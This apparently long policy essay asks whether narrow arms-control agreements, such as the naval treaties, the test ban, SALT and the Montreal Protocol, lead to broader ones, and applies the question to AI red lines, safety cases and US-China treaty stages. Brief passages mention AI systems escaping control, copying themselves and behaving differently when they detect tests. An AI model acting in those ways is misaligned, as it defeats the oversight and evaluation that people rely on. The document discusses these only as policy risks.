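Downs and colleagues call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The two ships that the United States converted to aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it knew of. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, mainly because its navy and nationalist politicians rejected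 a smaller fleet than America's. The treaty's history fits the theory that deep agreements need enforcement, although it is hard to see what punishment would have kept Japan in the treaty.

### Tests under the ground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake from a distance, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three. A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water avoided this dispute, because other countries could detect those tests from outside the country conducting them.

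After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground. By the usual counts, they carried out about 570 tests up to the end of 1963, roughly 30 a year, and almost 1,200 between 1964 and 1992, roughly 40 a year. In terms of slowing the two countries' weapons development, the treaty had a substitution rate of about 1, meaning that underground tests replaced the banned ones about one for one.

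The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked very well as a public health measure. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, around 5 per cent of the natural background, and has since dropped to about 0.005. Underground tests, which replaced tests in the air, normally release little radioactive material, so they caused far less fallout. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but they carried out far fewer tests than the superpowers had.

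The treaty's parties promised in its preamble to keep seeking a full test ban, but governments took 33 years to agree on one, and the United States and China have never ratified it. This is the best evidence for the view that narrow agreements replace broader ones. Much of the public pressure for a test ban had come from parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk. When the fallout stopped, so did most of the protest, and the arms race continued out of public view. The conditions military chiefs set for supporting the treaty also helped keep the underground testing programme going.

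Whether the partial test ban prevented a full one is less clear. The negotiators had tried for a full ban first but could not agree on inspections, so the chance of one in 1963 was probably not high. Five years later the same three governments signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which obliged most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The test ban may have made that treaty easier to reach by showing that the superpowers could agree.

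### Launchers and warheads

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, froze the number of land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Downs and colleagues regard it as a clear case of an agreement that required little change from either country. The United States had no such launchers under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both could also add missiles on submarines.

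The agreement froze the number of missiles but not how many warheads each could carry, and the number of warheads was the greater danger. By American estimates, the US total of long-range warheads rose from under 6,000 in 1972 to over 9,000 by 1979, while the Soviet total doubled from about 2,500 to about 5,000. The Americans had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, so the freeze did not start this increase and may not have sped it up. The two sides had discussed a ban on multiple warheads but failed to agree. Henry Kissinger, who ran the talks for President Nixon, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

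SALT II, signed in 1979, was a broader agreement but hardly a stricter one. It required some cuts in launchers but would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985. The total number of weapons, including cruise missiles, could have grown by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both militaries had planned anyway.

The 1991 START treaty made real cuts, reducing the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. Optimists see the 1972 agreements as a step towards START. Downs and colleagues doubt this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing by 1991 and might have cut its forces without a treaty.

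The history of arms inspection offers some evidence that narrow agreements lead to broader ones. SALT I barred the United States and the Soviet Union from using deliberate concealment to hinder each other's satellites. Chayes and Chayes recount that the United States nevertheless put opaque shelters over its missile silos during construction. SALT II then banned shelters that interfered with verification. By 1991, each country was letting the other's inspectors walk around its missile bases. The collapse of the Soviet Union may explain why the two sides wanted such large cuts, but they had already spent twenty years working out how to check compliance.

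### A treaty that grew

The Montreal Protocol began modestly. It froze the use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, and required rich countries to halve that use by about the end of the century. It also froze the use of three related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. American negotiators had asked for a cut of about 95 per cent in CFCs, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze.

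Downs and colleagues use the protocol as another example of a shallow agreement. They cite research that concluded the protocol mainly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

Members tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They have since added dozens of chemicals. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs too. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

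A treaty can therefore be shallow when governments sign it and deep ten years later.

### Why some treaties deepened

The designers of the Montreal Protocol expected to change it. Members can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds majority, and the decision binds even those that voted against it. In practice they have nearly always agreed by consensus. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes. The Washington treaty and SALT I had no comparable procedure, so every extension needed a new negotiation that any major power could block.

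Revision is especially important for narrow rules. Chayes and Chayes observe that precise wording creates loopholes, because people read a list of forbidden things as permission for everything else, so such rules need continuous revision.

Enforcement and money also helped. The protocol restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members to switch to alternatives. Downs and colleagues would expect a deepening treaty to need measures like these. The chemical companies also found substitutes they could sell, so compliance became cheaper as the rules became stricter.

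The most important difference is probably what the countries wanted. No government became safer by using more CFCs than its neighbours, and every government lost if the ozone layer thinned. Warships and warheads, by contrast, were valuable because a rival had fewer of them. The naval and missile treaties deepened only when the main rivals happened to want a limit at the same time.

Nobody gains from an advanced AI system that escapes everyone's control, so that danger resembles ozone depletion. But a more capable system also gives its owner an advantage over rivals, and unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, it has no harmless substitute. By this comparison, agreements about accidents and escaped systems are more likely to expand than agreements about military advantage.

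Four famous treaties are too few to show how often narrow agreements lead to broader ones, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the view that narrow agreements replace broader ones. In each case, governments settled for the narrow treaty after discussing something broader and failing to agree, so it did not displace a broader treaty that was ready to sign. If the narrow treaties did harm, they did it later, as the test ban may have done by removing the public's reason to protest.

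### Proving that a system will never do something

A narrow rule might also lead to broader safety without another treaty. Stuart Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council argue this in the Forum's 2025 article *AI red lines*. They don't expect a list of red lines on the behaviour of AI systems to cover everything that could go wrong, but they hope that complying with it will force developers to build AI differently.

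Suppose a regulator bars companies from releasing an AI system until they have shown that it will never copy itself. A company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Ordinary testing would hardly be enough, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system breaks the rule less than once in a million tasks would take about three million independent tests without a breach. Even those tests would prove little if the system could distinguish tests from real use. So the company would have to learn why its system acts as it does and how to control it. That knowledge would also help prevent harmful acts that no regulator had listed.

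If this works, the rule also reduces risk on the routes it leaves open, which makes *f* negative. With *s* at 0.5, the agreement in the invented case leaves 80 per cent of the risk. If the work of proving compliance also lowers the remaining risk by 30 per cent, 56 per cent is left (0.8 × 0.7). More than half of the total reduction then comes from the engineering rather than the ban.

The argument fails if the regulator accepts a simple filter as proof. A company could attach a program that scans a system's answers and blocks any that describe how to make a pathogen. The filter might stop most forbidden answers, but the company would learn nothing about the system behind it, and the filter would do nothing about fraud or deception, so the 30 per cent bonus would disappear. If the regulator's certificate made people think the company understood its system, *f* would become positive. The World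 Economic Forum article says compliance must go "well beyond simple output filters".

Disconnection, like filtering, is an easy way to comply. A government can keep AI systems disconnected from launch equipment without understanding them at all, so a ban on AI launches forces no safety research. The acts that are easiest to block are therefore poor choices for a rule meant to improve AI engineering in general.

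The article calls for red lines that are clear, universal, and aimed at acts nearly everyone finds unacceptable. A simple barrier is often enough to satisfy a clear rule. Vague rules are harder to satisfy with so little effort, but they are also harder to enforce. The article acknowledges, for instance, that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice is useful depends on what the user already knows.

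A ban on breaking into computer systems may come closest to offering both advantages. Investigators can usually establish whether an agent broke in. A filter would either miss attacks or make the agent useless, because an agent that writes software and manages networks uses many of the same commands for legitimate work. To comply, OpenAI would have had to discover before July 2026 that training had made its agents too persistent, which is the kind of discovery hoped for in the article.

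Regulators are likely to set a standard that the main companies can already meet, since a stricter one would keep every leading product off the market. The article describes mathematical proof as the gold standard, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large neural network. A regulator who required one would in effect ban advanced systems until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, but companies and rival governments would resist it as strongly as they would an open ban.

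### From a declaration to a halt

Another way to broaden a narrow agreement is to plan the later steps in advance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a complete treaty and sketch six stages by which the United States and China might reach it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably be disastrous. They present the stages as a hypothetical path and don't recommend it as the right one.

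| Stage | What the two countries would do | Nearest equivalent in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rule out some uses of AI; promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI; begin research on verification | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2 | Set up secure channels; tell each other every year about their most consequential systems; give notice of large training runs | A channel for AI incidents, still being set up |
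| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how chips are used | None |
| 4 | Put the full treaty into force | None |
| 5 and 6 | Use the time to solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence safely | None |

The full treaty demands far more than the early stages, which ask governments to talk, disclose some facts and give up a few activities. It would forbid any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips into a monitored building (16 such chips were worth about half a million dollars in 2025). The enforcement is equally severe, as Downs and colleagues would predict, and ranges from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centres of a country that breaks the rules.

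A good record in the first two stages would therefore be weak evidence that either country would accept the fourth. Stage three is more informative because, if American and Chinese engineers tried out methods of checking chips in a few real data centres, each side would learn whether verification works before giving anything up. That would remove one of the obstacles that stopped a full test ban in 1963.

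The draft also has a revision procedure similar to the Montreal Protocol's. A technical body could change definitions and thresholds as AI methods improve, unless the council that runs the treaty vetoed the change. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would have to agree unanimously on larger amendments. All the treaty's members would meet every three years to review it.

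The stages have no timetable, which may be their greatest weakness. Nine years passed between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the end of most CFC production in rich countries, and closing the cruiser gap took eight. Scher and colleagues warn that better training methods and the spread of chips could make their treaty unworkable if governments wait. Slow stages suit a danger that builds over decades, but governments might have to skip some if AI systems could soon do most AI research.

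### What a signature reveals

The view that narrow agreements lead to broader ones depends on trust, and a promise that requires little sacrifice gives a rival little reason for trust. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use superior AI only for defence. If a defensive government would sign a ban on AI launch decisions 95 per cent of the time, and an aggressive one 90 per cent of the time, Washington's signature would raise Beijing's estimate to only about 51 per cent. The estimate would rise to 80 per cent if Washington instead made a commitment that 80 per cent of defensive governments but only 20 per cent of aggressive ones would make.

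In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what commitments of that more revealing kind might look like. They consider a scenario in which the United States expects to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. The United States would want to convince that rival that it does not intend to use such power, but an aggressive United States would want to do the same until it was ready to act.

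Many familiar signals of peaceful intent are useless because an aggressive government could send them and still use its advantage later. Suppose it would gain 1,000 units by doing so. It would spend 50 now to look peaceful, because money already spent makes no difference to what it does later. It would also break a public promise if the damage to its reputation came to only 100. It would keep its word if breaking it meant forfeiting 1,100. One way to arrange this is to keep a large share of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise.

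Powerful AI might make its owner so rich that losing the deposited chips hardly mattered, or so strong that the owner could take them back. A president might also make the promise sincerely and be succeeded by one with different aims. Patell and Guest say that such a deposit is far outside anything the United States would consider today.

They are more hopeful about less extreme situations, which are more likely. A rival probably isn't sure that overwhelming power is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would misuse it. Several modest measures together might then keep the rival from attacking. Their examples include training AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, appointing officials with a record of caution, and giving Congress more control over the first use of force.

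On one view, diplomatic talks are weak evidence of good intentions, but they provide the contacts and meeting places that governments need to negotiate more demanding commitments. A narrow agreement can be useful in the same way. Its text is weak evidence of what either side wants, but the people who carry it out may learn a good deal.

### Confidence-building

Lonergan pointed out in November 2026 that the new US–China dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They could therefore succeed without leading to a treaty if they keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit any weapons, but both governments thought it worth keeping.

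Measures of this kind have sometimes led to broader agreements. In the Helsinki agreement of 1975, European and North American states said they would give each other three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to six weeks and agreed not to refuse foreign inspections. Four years later, NATO and the Soviet bloc agreed to deep cuts in their tanks and artillery. The 1986 inspections had given both sides useful practice, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power since the Helsinki agreement, and he wanted to cut Soviet forces. Without him, the agreements on exercises might not have led to cuts in weapons.

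The AI channel would require some new institutions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to do it. Those reporting rules would be useful at home even if nobody used the channel. They would also give each country a group of officials who understood AI accidents and knew their counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

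The dialogue may also include testing. Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared methods would be a small start on Scher and colleagues' third stage, because two governments can't agree on a limit if they measure danger differently.

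There is currently little sign of a broader treaty that these measures could displace. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. If he is right, *q*₀ is low, and even a fairly weak agreement is worth having. The concern that narrow agreements replace broader ones would matter more under a later president who wanted a broader treaty and had to persuade voters that the country didn't already have one.
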